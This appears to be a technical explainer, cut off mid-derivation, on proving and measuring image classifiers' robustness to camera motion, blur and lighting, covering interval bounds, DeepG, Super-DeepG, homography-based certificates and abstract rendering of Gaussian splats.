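# Certifying and measuring image classifiers' robustness to changes of viewpoint and lighting

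## What it means to certify or to measure robustness

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign". It is robust to a change if its label stays correct when the change happens. Moving the camera or changing the light can alter every pixel of a picture without changing the object in it. Some researchers try to certify a classifier, which means proving that its label cannot change while the camera or the light stays within stated limits. Others measure robustness by searching for views that cause errors or by estimating how often errors occur.

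*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a car driving towards a stop sign. Between one frame and the next, the car rolls forward, a bump tips it slightly, and the steering turns it a degree or two to the left. That turn is a change in yaw, which is rotation about the vertical axis (pitch is tilting forward or back, and roll is tilting to one side). These movements shift the sign's edges across the pixel grid and slightly change the shape of its outline. A human driver would not notice the difference, but the classifier might label the sign "speed limit" in one of those frames.

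### Adversarial examples and pixel-norm balls

Such a frame is an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification" or other misbehaviour in a deployed model. The name comes from security research, where an attacker computes the modification, which is often too faint for a person to see. The definition does not require the modification to be faint, and it can be an ordinary change of view.

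*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration. It tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier, on renderings of 30 three-dimensional computer models of things found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck. The network got 83% right on common views, but the median object scored 3.09% when its position and rotation were random. Many of those random poses are upside down or far away, so the lower figure is a poor guide to everyday driving. More worryingly, small turns from poses that the network recognised could also cause errors. The smallest such turns that the team found were 10.31° in yaw, 8.02° in pitch and 9.17° in roll, though these are not typical.

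It is debatable whether this counts as an attack. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places pose changes on the border between adversarial robustness and the separate problem of inputs unlike the training data, and an upside-down bus seems closer to the second. Newer networks still have trouble with unusual viewpoints. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the vision model DINOv3 generally did best across viewpoints but was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme views.

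Most proofs about neural networks cover something simpler than a camera motion, the pixel-norm ball. This is the set of all images within a distance ε of a given image x₀:

B_p(x₀, ε) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε }

With p = ∞, the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. A radius of ε = 2/255 then allows every pixel to change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps, independently of its neighbours.

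The ball describes sensor noise reasonably well but camera motion badly. Suppose a small yaw moves a sharp edge between white paint and a black background by one pixel. The pixels along that edge jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so a ball that contains the new frame needs a radius near 1. A ball of that size contains practically every image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. Durand and colleagues argue more generally that a large enough ball may contain the frames from a moving camera, but it contains so much else that the proof fails. A small ball leaves out the frames that matter and is full of speckled images that no camera movement would produce.

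### The set of images a camera can take

A better description starts from how an image is formed. The image-forming function I(s, c, ℓ) maps a scene s, a camera pose c and lighting ℓ to an image. The pose is six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Alcorn and colleagues define their renderer similarly, with separate parameters for the object's shape and texture, the background, the camera and the lights. A real camera's optics and electronics determine the function, while a rendering program computes it with code that only approximates the optics.

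A robustness claim fixes most of these inputs and lets a few vary. Call the varying ones κ and their permitted range B; for example, κ is yaw and B runs from 0° to 5°. Writing I(κ) for the resulting image, the image set is

Ω_B = { I(κ) : κ ∈ B }

If only yaw varies, this set is a curve in the space of all possible images. It contains infinitely many images, each specified by a single number, the yaw angle.

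Proof software usually cannot work with the curve itself, so it uses an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole curve and other images too. The simplest kind gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value over the range. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes these two bounding images for a toy bulldozer as the camera slides 10 cm sideways. Every pixel of every frame along the way lies between its values in the two images.

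### Three different claims

Let f be the classifier and y the correct label. A certificate is a proof of this statement:

f(I(κ)) = y for every κ ∈ B

A certificate for an image guarantees that no pose or lighting within a stated range changes the label. The share of images that can be certified may depend heavily on that range, so a claim of certification against yaw is incomplete without the number of degrees. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Durand and colleagues could certify 76% of test images against yaw up to 1°, 25% up to 5° and none up to 10°.

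A statistical certificate concerns the same statement about every κ, but random samples S support it, and an unlucky draw can mislead. Whenever the statement is false,

Pr_S [ the procedure still issues a certificate for B ] ≤ δ

for some small δ such as 0.001. The chance here lies in the procedure's own sampling and has nothing to do with how often the camera reaches a given pose. Random smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly varied copies of the input, is the main way to get such guarantees.

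A bound on the failure rate is a weaker kind of statement:

Pr_{κ∼D} [ f(I(κ)) ≠ y ] ≤ p

In words, if the conditions follow the distribution D, errors occur with probability at most p. The distribution replaces the earlier range. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), which concerns camera-guided robots, specifies one exactly, with each rotation uniform between −1° and 1°, each shift uniform between −1 and 1 millimetre, and all six independent. In practice such a bound is usually also based on a finite sample of conditions, so it has its own confidence level.

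An example shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose the stop-sign classifier is right at every yaw from 0° to 5° except between 3.00° and 3.01°. If yaw is uniform over the range, the failure rate is 0.2%, so a claim of "at most 1%" is true. The certificate's claim that the classifier is right at every angle is false, and a statistical certificate for the full range could be issued only through a rare unlucky draw. A tester who tries 100 random angles will miss the failure interval about 82% of the time. Whether the interval matters depends on who or what chooses the angle. It probably matters little for a car that passes through it in a thousandth of a second, but someone who can choose where to mount a fake sign will aim for it.

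### Proof bounds from below, search from above

One misclassified frame is enough to refute a certificate's claim, but testing finitely many frames cannot prove it. The rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, reflect this. A verifier is software that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a given set. For each problem, it may report a proof, a counterexample or no answer. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, when two verifiers disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that claims a counterexample, because anyone can check the claim by running the network on that input.

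The previous year's contest shows how unreliable search can be as a substitute for proof. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the input set, refines the most extreme points, and reports "proved" if it finds no counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the tool's own description of that answer as "high-confidence but unsound". On the main set of problems, the organisers counted 55 wrong or unsupported answers from SobolBox, or 437 when they also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. No other tool had more than 20 under either rule.

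The same asymmetry governs scores over a whole test set. The quantity of interest is worst-case accuracy: the share of test images for which the label is right at every κ in the range. Nobody can usually compute it. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate, can only be too low, because some robust images defeat the proof method. Accuracy under attack, the share still correct after a search for the worst parameters, can only be too high, because the search may have missed something. Hence

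certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a verifier certifies 40 of 100 test images, and a search finds a misclassified pose for each of 35 others, counting any that the classifier got wrong to begin with. The remaining 25 are undecided. Certified accuracy is 40%, accuracy under attack is 65%, and the true robust accuracy is between the two. If a stronger search then finds misclassified poses for 10 of the undecided images and a tighter proof certifies another 8, the range narrows to 48–55%, although the classifier has not changed.

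Real brackets can be wide enough to upset a ranking. Ladner and colleagues list two networks for small colour photographs, both facing a pixel-norm ball of radius 2/255, with 1,000 seconds of computing allowed per image:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Worst-case accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
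| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |

The last column is a sum. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network's bracket contains the standard network's entire bracket, so the wide network may well be more robust, with robustness that is just harder to prove.

People have misread the upper bound more often than the lower one. NIST notes a history of published defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. The early scores correctly measured accuracy under the weak attacks, but people mistook them for worst-case accuracy.

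### Pushing bounds through a network

How can software prove something about infinitely many images? The basic method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network layer by layer. Take a "photograph" of two pixels. Over the permitted yaw range, x₁ stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The network's first layer is linear:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁

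Next comes a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. Call the results h₁ and h₂. The last step computes the margin, the score for "stop sign" minus the score for its only rival:

m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.55

If m is positive for every permitted input, the label stays the same. A linear step is bounded by combining the extremes of its inputs in the least favourable way. The smallest z₁ comes from the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂, which give 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. For the ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the interval is enough.

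| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| z₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| m | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The lower bound on the margin is negative, so the proof fails, even though no input in the box produces a negative margin. Reaching −0.05 would require both h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.6. But h₂ = 0.6 requires x₁ = 0.6, while h₁ = 0 requires x₁ to be no larger than x₂, which never exceeds 0.5. The intervals don't capture the fact that h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₁.

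Better methods keep some of that dependence. The trouble comes from h₁, whose ReLU is unstable: z₁ can be negative or positive, so the function's kink lies inside the interval. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which encloses the kinked function between straight lines. The lower line is h₁ ≥ αz₁, and the software may choose any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0 the bound on the margin is −0.05 again. With α = 1 the x₁ terms cancel:

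m ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + 0.55 = 0.55 − x₂ ≥ 0.05

The proof now succeeds on the same network with the same inputs. When even the best slopes don't yield a proof, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, z₁ < 0 and z₁ ≥ 0. Within each case the ReLU is a straight line, so that source of error disappears. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine linear bounds with this kind of splitting, known as branch and bound.

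Splitting can be slow. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the trade-off as a theorem: a method that makes a fixed number of passes with loose bounds never proves anything false but may leave true statements unproved, while a method that always reaches an answer needs, in the worst case, time exponential in the number of ambiguous ReLUs. Fifty of them could mean 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion. This is why verifiers have time limits and leave some images undecided.

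A failed proof is therefore not a counterexample. Both pixels in the example depend on the same yaw angle, so the box around them contains combinations that no angle produces. Even an input in the box with a negative margin might be a picture that the camera could never take. Only a particular κ with f(I(κ)) ≠ y proves that the classifier fails. Durand and colleagues obtained no certificates for traffic-sign networks under any of six camera motions, but 178 of the checks are not known failures because the verifier ran out of time on them.

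A reported proof can also be wrong, because verifiers have bugs. On the main problem set of the 2026 contest, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one wrong or unsupported answer, while a new, unfinished tool gave 955 such answers. Many verifiers also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but actual hardware rounds. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check. For now, the contest accepts a "proved" verdict unless somebody produces a counterexample.

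### The regulator's sense of "certified"

In aviation and other regulated industries, engineers instead use "certification" to mean an authority's decision that a product meets the rules and may enter service. Durand and colleagues, two of whom work at the aircraft company Joby Aviation, use both senses in their paper. They tested a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible, and certified, in the mathematical sense, 16% of test images against camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of 1°. They also hope that such proofs will support the certification of aircraft systems by regulators.

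"Approval" is a clearer name for the regulator's decision. A certificate covers one network, one test image and one range of parameters, and is at most part of the evidence that an authority reviews. The runway network is a low-stakes aid that informs a pilot's decision, and an authority might conceivably approve a similar network on other evidence, with almost no certificates. It might also reject a network that has a certificate for every test image, because the parameter range left out fog.

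## Proofs for flat scenes and image-plane transformations

The two-pixel example started from known ranges for its pixels. For a real photograph, software first has to work out how each pixel changes as the camera turns, and prove that the answer holds at every angle in the range. Researchers first did this for simpler changes called image-plane transformations, which rotate, shift, stretch or shear the whole picture within its own plane. Much the same method now covers real camera movements, as long as the scene is flat or the camera only rotates.

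### From an angle to a proof

Most later work builds on DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues presented in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* in 2019. Their running example is a picture of a handwritten digit rotated by an angle φ between 0 and 45° (0.785 radians). To find the value of the pixel at (5, 1) in the rotated picture, the software rotates that position back by φ and looks up the resulting point in the original. At 45° the point is (2.83, 4.24), which lies between pixels, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. The result is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

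Doing this at every angle would trace a curve G(φ), the pixel's value at rotation angle φ. The curve bends, and it can have a kink wherever the source spot moves from one group of four pixels to the next. Verifiers work best with straight lines, so DeepG bounds the curve with one line below it and one above.

It begins with samples. At φ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, then finds the line that stays at or below all five points and as close to them as possible:

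1.07 − 0.90φ

This line can exceed the pixel's value at angles between or beyond the samples, so it is not yet a valid lower bound. At 45° it gives 0.36, but the pixel's value is 0.30.

To repair it, DeepG needs the largest violation anywhere in the range. Write J(φ) for the violation, the line's height minus G(φ). No finite set of samples can find its maximum for certain, but a Lipschitz constant can limit it. This is a number L such that J never changes by more than L per unit of φ. On an interval of width h with midpoint m,

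J(φ) ≤ J(m) + L·h/2

Suppose that J(m) is 0.02, L is 2 and h is 0.1. Then the violation is at most 0.12 anywhere in the interval, including at angles that nobody tried. Halving the interval halves the last term, so the software keeps splitting the worst intervals until the answer is within a chosen tolerance. In the digit example the search returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, and DeepG lowers the line by the sum of the two:

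G(φ) ≥ 0.97 − 0.90φ for every φ from 0 to 45°

The same procedure gives the upper line and both lines for every other pixel. A verifier then takes these lines as input. If it proves that every picture between the lines gets the right label, then every rotated picture does too.

Because all these lines depend on the same φ, the verifier can rule out pictures in which one pixel has its 5° value while its neighbour has its 40° value. It can't do this with simple intervals, which give each pixel a separate lowest and highest value. For digits rotated by up to 30° either way, simple intervals certified 7.1% of the correctly classified test images and DeepG certified 87.8%. For shifts of up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, the figures were 0% and 77%.

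Bounding the whole calculation at once also helps, because bounding each step separately adds slack that accumulates. When Balunović and colleagues bounded each addition and multiplication separately, still with lines, they certified 14% of images for shifts of a quarter of a pixel, compared with 90% for DeepG.

### Tighter and faster bounds

A single line fits a curved path badly. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, therefore allow several on each side. Their method, PWL, uses the higher of two lines as the lower bound:

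max(w₁κ + b₁, w₂κ + b₂) ≤ G(κ)

Here κ is the parameter, such as an angle, and each w and b are a line's slope and intercept. For the same small convolutional network that reads digits, adding the second line raised the certified share from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10°. On small colour photographs, PWL certified 66%, against 54.2% for DeepG, but most of that gain came from a stronger verifier. Single lines reached 65% with that verifier.

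The latest version is Super-DeepG, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, described in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, April 2026). It keeps DeepG's type of bound but removes its slow searches. The best line below a set of samples always touches at least one of them, so a formula can list the candidate lines without an optimiser. For the Lipschitz correction, Super-DeepG cuts the range into equal slices and checks them all together. Both changes suit graphics processors, which do many small calculations at once.

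On digits rotated by up to 30° either way, DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds, a speed-up of 526 times. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The speed makes it practical to divide the range into small pieces, such as 0° to 1° and 1° to 2°, and certify each one separately. Together, these certificates cover the whole range. Smaller pieces help because the curve is nearly straight over each one. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of the test images with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces. The 98% included every image that the network had classified correctly.

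This result explains why DeepG left about 12% of the correctly classified digits without a certificate in 2019, although a search of 100 random rotations per image found no errors. Those digits were robust, but DeepG's bounds were too loose to prove it. Certification is still difficult on harder problems. For rotations of up to 5° on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images on a network with 59% ordinary accuracy.

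### From a turning picture to a moving camera

Rolling a camera does rotate the picture in its own plane. Yaw and pitch do something else, because they stretch one side of the picture more than the other. The exact mapping between two pinhole-camera views of a flat surface is a homography, and Durand and colleagues built a verification method around its textbook formula:

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

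H is a 3×3 matrix. Multiplying it by a pixel's position, written (u, v, 1), and dividing the result by its third entry gives the pixel's position in the second view.

K contains the camera's focal length f, in pixels, and the point (x_c, y_c) where the camera's axis meets the image. Its inverse K⁻¹ turns a pixel into a direction in space. The rotation R and translation t describe the movement. A point X in the first camera's coordinates is at RX + t in the second camera's. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and every point X on the surface satisfies nᵀX + d = 0. If n has length 1, the surface is |d| away from the first camera.

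The formula follows in two lines. For a point on the surface, −nᵀX/d equals 1, so multiplying t by it changes nothing:

RX + t = RX − t nᵀX / d = (R − t nᵀ / d) X

The final K turns the new direction back into a pixel.

The flatness assumption matters only for the term with t. If the camera rotates about its optical centre, t is zero and H = K R K⁻¹, which does not depend on n or d. All points along one line of sight then move together in the image, whatever their depth. When the camera translates, the shift depends on depth. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10 cm step to the side shifts an object 5 m away by 20 pixels and one 50 m away by only 2. For a flat surface, n and d give the depth at every pixel, but scenes with varied depth, or with one object hiding another, need a three-dimensional model.

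The exemption for rotation doesn't cover a vehicle's turns, because vehicles don't turn about their cameras. If a camera is mounted two metres ahead of the point a car turns about, a 5° turn also moves the camera 17 cm sideways.

### One pixel through a yaw

For a yaw of ψ, the formula gives the source position of each pixel directly. Write a = u − x_c for the pixel's distance to the right of the image centre and b = v − y_c for its distance below. Then

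u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

v₀ = y_c + f · b / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

Suppose that the focal length is 100 pixels, and take a pixel 20 to the right of the centre and 10 below it.

| Yaw | Source, right of centre | Source, below centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| 2.5° | 24.58 | 10.10 |
| 5° | 29.26 | 10.22 |

The second half of the turn moves the source slightly further than the first half. A pixel 20 to the left of the centre moves 8.94 over the full 5°, compared with 9.26 here. No combination of rotating, shifting and shearing the picture reproduces this uneven stretch.

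Suppose the photograph is black in the column 29 pixels right of the centre and white in the next one. At 5° the source is 26% of the way from the black column to the white one, so the pixel's value is 0.26. Another 0.4° of yaw turns it completely white. A pixel can change several times like this in one turn. In an example from Durand and colleagues, a pixel of a stop-sign photograph goes from black to white and then to grey between 0° and 10°.

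The remaining steps are again sampling, fitting lines and applying a Lipschitz correction. The new difficulty is the denominator, f cos ψ − a sin ψ. If it reached zero, the source position would go to infinity and the usual argument for a Lipschitz constant would fail. In the tests, that would require a yaw of at least 72°, far beyond the range of any certificate. Durand and colleagues also sped up the procedure. For digits rotated in the image plane by up to 5°, their version takes 7 seconds per image, compared with 88 for PWL.

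### Certified camera movements

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition against six camera movements, using 100 images from each data set. The table gives the percentage of images certified for a two-layer digit network, a basic network for small colour photographs and a traffic-sign network.

| Camera movement | Range | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
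| Roll | 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

For digits under yaw, the decline from 76% at 1° to nothing at 10° is gradual, with 57% at 3° and 41% at 4°.

These degrees and metres are partly a convention. Benchmark images of digits come without camera information, so the team chose a focal length that made the angles reasonable. Their formulas for the three translations also assume that the picture lies flat on the ground below a level camera, like a road marking, so moving the camera to the right shears the image. If the picture were upright and facing the camera, like a traffic sign, the same movement would shift the image sideways. The high figures for sideways movement are therefore better evidence about road markings than about traffic signs.

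The runway network is closer to an application. The team shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels to suit current verifiers, and the network labelled 594 of 656 test images correctly. The certified shares are low, at 16% for 10 cm shifts and 1% for 1° rotations, and count only correctly labelled images.

In April 2026 the team corrected an error in the PWL code they had built on. The code had left the slope of the fitted line (0.90 in the rotating-digit example) out of its value for L. If L is too small, the Lipschitz correction can also be too small, and a supposedly proved bound may fail at some angle. The detailed results are the same in the original conference supplement and the corrected version, and Durand and colleagues do not state whether they reran the experiments. Super-DeepG reuses PWL's code for L, and it is unclear whether the error affects Super-DeepG's figures.

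### Why so few certificates?

Durand and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of "systematic weaknesses" and practical vulnerabilities. They may be right, but the certified shares alone cannot establish this. The team reports no search for misclassified poses, so the shares cannot be compared with accuracy under attack.

Balunović and colleagues trained a digit network in the ordinary way and tried 100 random shifts of each image, up to two pixels in each direction. They found real errors for 52% of the images and could certify only 12%. When they added shifted digits to the training data, the search found errors for 4%, but DeepG still certified only 46.5%. About half of the images therefore had neither a known error nor a proof. A hundred random tries is a weak search, so it may have missed errors in some of these images, but it seems unlikely that it missed them in most.

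Loose bounds probably explain much of the gap. At any given angle, they let each pixel take any value between its two lines, independently of its neighbours, so the verifier has to cover speckled images as well as rotated ones. Durand and colleagues used a Lipschitz tolerance of 0.01, which can loosen each bound by that amount. This is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, slightly more than the pixel-norm radius at which many proofs already fail for networks trained to resist noise. A network without such training may misclassify the speckled images even if it handles every camera angle correctly.

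DeepG's tests support this explanation. For small rotations combined with scaling, Balunović and colleagues reduced the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01, and the certified share rose from 54.8% to 96.5% on the same network. When they added training against pixel noise in the experiment with shifted digits, the certified share rose from 46.5% to 77%, while the success rate of the random search fell only from 4% to 1%. The extra training seems to have made the network much easier to certify but only slightly more robust to shifts.

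The runway network was not trained against noise, but its training images included random rotations of up to 10° and random changes of perspective. It would be surprising if a 1° turn really caused errors in 99% of the images that it had labelled correctly. The traffic-sign network is also known to be weak against pixel noise, so its zero may be poor evidence about camera angles. Searching the one-dimensional range of yaw for errors would take little computation and would help to show how often each network really fails.

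A verifier's "counterexample" does not settle whether the classifier is robust, because it may be one of the speckled pictures that no real transformation produces. Batten and colleagues tested 50 digits under a small shear. With single-line bounds, they list 80% as falsified and 20% as verified. With two-line bounds, they verify 26%. At least three digits therefore had both a supposed counterexample and a proof of robustness. If the proofs are correct, no shear produces those counterexamples.

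Timeouts account for another part. The 178 timeouts for traffic signs are out of 600 checks, if all 100 images went through all six movements. The main results report them, but the detailed table in the supplement marks none. On a wider version of the basic photograph network, the verifier certified only 6 of 100 images against 5° of yaw and ran out of time on 50 others. With more time, the certified share could have been anywhere from 6% to 56%.

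Wide ranges make all of this worse. The Super-DeepG experiments show how much a proof can gain from cutting a range into short pieces. Durand and colleagues call this the usual remedy for large movements, but they did not split the ranges in their yaw results. The zero for digits at 10° therefore means only that the proof failed when it tried to cover all 10° at once, and some of those digits may well be robust over the full range.

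### Pixels from outside the photograph

Turning a camera brings scenery into view that the original photograph doesn't contain. In the worked example, if the picture is 64 pixels wide, a 5° yaw leaves about nine columns at the right edge with no source pixels. The software has to fill them with made-up values, which is called padding. The standard choice in benchmarks is black, which adds a hard border that a real camera would not capture.

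Durand and colleagues tested how much this matters for small colour photographs under yaw:

| Padding | Certified, 0–2.5° | Certified, 0–5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | 33% | 7% |
| Repeat the edge pixels | 42% | 8% |
| Mirror the picture | 42% | 9% |
| Wrap round from the other side | 35% | 7% |

At 2.5°, a more natural border raises the certification rate by eight percentage points, so the filled-in pixels explain some of the failures to certify. At 5° they explain almost none, and mirroring produced no certificates for the traffic signs.

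Better padding also doesn't make the claim more accurate. A mirrored strip of sky and hedge is still made up, and a real camera might capture a second sign there. Padding matters less if the original photograph is wider than the classifier's input, because the software can then fill the new columns from the photograph.

### Camera shake

A camera that moves while its shutter is open also blurs the picture, and this turns out to be much easier to verify. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, describe the blur as a convolution, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours. The table of weights is the kernel. For a streak three pixels long, the three weights along the streak are each one third. A strength z then runs from 0, the original picture, to 1, the full blur:

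x(z) = original + z · (blurred − original)

This formula is already linear in z, so there is no curve to enclose and no Lipschitz correction to make. The team puts it in front of the network as an extra layer, with z as the only input. Any counterexample is then a value of z, which produces a picture that really belongs to the family.

The verifier settled every case within its time limit, even for ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters. With three-pixel streaks at strengths up to 0.2, Brückner and Lomuscio certified 46 or 47 of 50 photographs, depending on the direction of the streak. With nine-pixel streaks at strengths up to 1, they certified between 17 and 21. Direction mattered more on digits. For the longest streaks at full strength, 36 of 45 cases passed with vertical blur and only 13 with blur along one of the diagonals. Because the verifier never timed out and the pixel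 bounds were not loose, the cases that failed are real errors on blurred pictures.

The same study includes a comparison with an older method that covers every three-by-three kernel with weights between 0 and 1. That method encloses the possible images in a box by letting each pixel range from the lowest to the highest value in its neighbourhood. On the digit networks, it certified none of the 45 cases, while the new method certified at least 42 with particular blurring and sharpening kernels of the same size, at strengths up to 1. The older method covers more kernels, so some of its failures may reflect real errors by the network. But its boxes also contain images that no single kernel could produce, and these can make certification fail even when the network is robust to every kernel covered.

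The blur family is a limited model of camera motion because it leaves the viewpoint unchanged and gives every part of the picture the same streak. When a camera translates, nearby objects smear more than distant ones. The strength z also controls the mix of the original and blurred pictures, not the length of the streak. At z = 0.5, a nine-pixel kernel puts 56% of the weight on the original pixel and spreads the rest over the other eight. A certificate for this nine-pixel family therefore does not cover an ordinary five-pixel streak.

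### Several movements at once

Each of Durand and colleagues' camera certificates covers a single movement, with the other five held at zero. The car in the stop-sign example moves forward, pitches and yaws at the same time. Separate certificates for the three movements do not cover the combination, because a classifier might tolerate each movement alone but fail when they occur together.

The method extends to several parameters. Balunović and colleagues combined four for digits: rotation, scaling, and small changes in contrast and brightness. They certified 34% of images, and their random search found no errors in any. However, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of parameters, because Super-DeepG's Lipschitz correction divides each parameter's range into slices and checks every combination. With 250 slices each, which is enough for a 1° rotation of a digit, the six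 parameters of a camera pose would give 244 trillion combinations.

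## Proofs that use a three-dimensional model of the scene

A homography only rearranges the pixels of one photograph, which is not enough for a scene with depth. When the camera shifts, near objects move farther across the picture than distant ones, an effect known as parallax. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a lamp post 5 m away stands in front of a wide sign 10 m away. Moving the camera 10 cm to the side shifts the post by 20 pixels and the sign by 10, which uncovers a 10-pixel-wide strip of the sign that is missing from the first photograph.

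Software therefore needs a scene model to prove anything about the second view. This model describes shape and appearance so that the software can compute the image at any camera pose. The software must also bound the output of a whole rendering program over a range of poses before a verifier can analyze the classifier. Durand and colleagues consider avoiding both requirements an advantage of homographies.

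### Meshes, radiance fields and splats

A triangle mesh represents surfaces as many small triangles, each with corner positions and a colour or texture. To colour a pixel, the renderer finds the nearest triangle along the line of sight.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and an opacity. For each pixel, the renderer queries the network at a series of points along the line of sight and blends the results. Training uses photographs of the scene taken from many sides.

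Gaussian splats are soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each has a centre, a covariance matrix that sets its size and orientation, an opacity and a colour. Software fits these values to photographs. A model of a toy bulldozer may need about 44,000 splats, and a model of an airport more than 600,000.

Radiance fields and splats share a blending formula. Number the samples along the line of sight from front to back, and let sample i have colour cᵢ and block a fraction aᵢ of the light behind it. The pixel's value is

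p = Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ · (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aᵢ₋₁)

The product is the share of sample i's light that gets past everything in front of it.

Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues worked out bounds for meshes first, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2024). According to Li and colleagues, the method finds the range of depths each triangle could have at each pixel while the camera moves, then merges the triangles by depth. This produces an interval image, which gives every pixel a lowest and a highest value for red, green and blue. The camera can shift but not rotate. In March 2025, Li and colleagues extended the idea to splats and to rotation, and their software ran 2 to 14 times faster than the mesh method with similar precision.

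### From camera pose to pixel bounds

Li and colleagues' method, abstract rendering, follows the renderer step by step and replaces each number with bounds. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025 also covers radiance fields.

A scene with one splat is enough to show the steps. The splat is white and is 2 m in front of a camera, against a black background. The camera has a focal length of 100 pixels and can slide up to 10 cm to the right.

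1. In the camera's coordinates, the splat's centre is between 0 and 10 cm to the left.
2. On the image plane, the centre is between 0 and 5 pixels to the left of the middle.
3. The splat's opacity at the middle pixel is o · exp(−q/2), where o is its peak opacity and q is the squared distance to its centre, measured in units of the splat's width. With o = 0.8 and a width of 5 pixels, the opacity falls from 0.8 to 0.485 during the slide.
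4. Nothing else is in the way, so the pixel's value lies between 0.485 and 0.8.

Nobody can read off the extremes like this when thousands of splats overlap, so Li and colleagues use CROWN, the linear-bound method on which the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds. CROWN bounds each operation below and above by linear functions, as with the ReLU in the two-pixel example, and passes the results on to the next operation. This gives every pixel a lower and an upper bound, which CROWN then carries through the classifier. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the classifier is certified for the whole pose range.

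Standard tools handle most of the renderer's operations, but they bound the rest very loosely or not at all. The first of these is matrix inversion.

### Inverting an uncertain matrix

For a splat that is not round, the squared distance in step 3 is

q = (u − μ)ᵀ X⁻¹ (u − μ)

where u is the pixel's position, μ is the splat's centre on the image plane, and X is its 2×2 covariance matrix there. The textbook inverse divides by the determinant of X. The same uncertain entries appear above and below the division, and separate bounds allow an entry to be large in one place and small in the other. If the determinant might be close to zero, the quotient can become enormous.

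Li and colleagues expand the inverse around a fixed matrix X₀, for example the one at the middle of the pose range:

X⁻¹ = X₀⁻¹ (I + Δ + Δ² + …), with Δ = −(X − X₀) X₀⁻¹

The software inverts only X₀, which it knows exactly, and then adds and multiplies. If it stops after the k-th power, the error is at most

‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖Δ‖)

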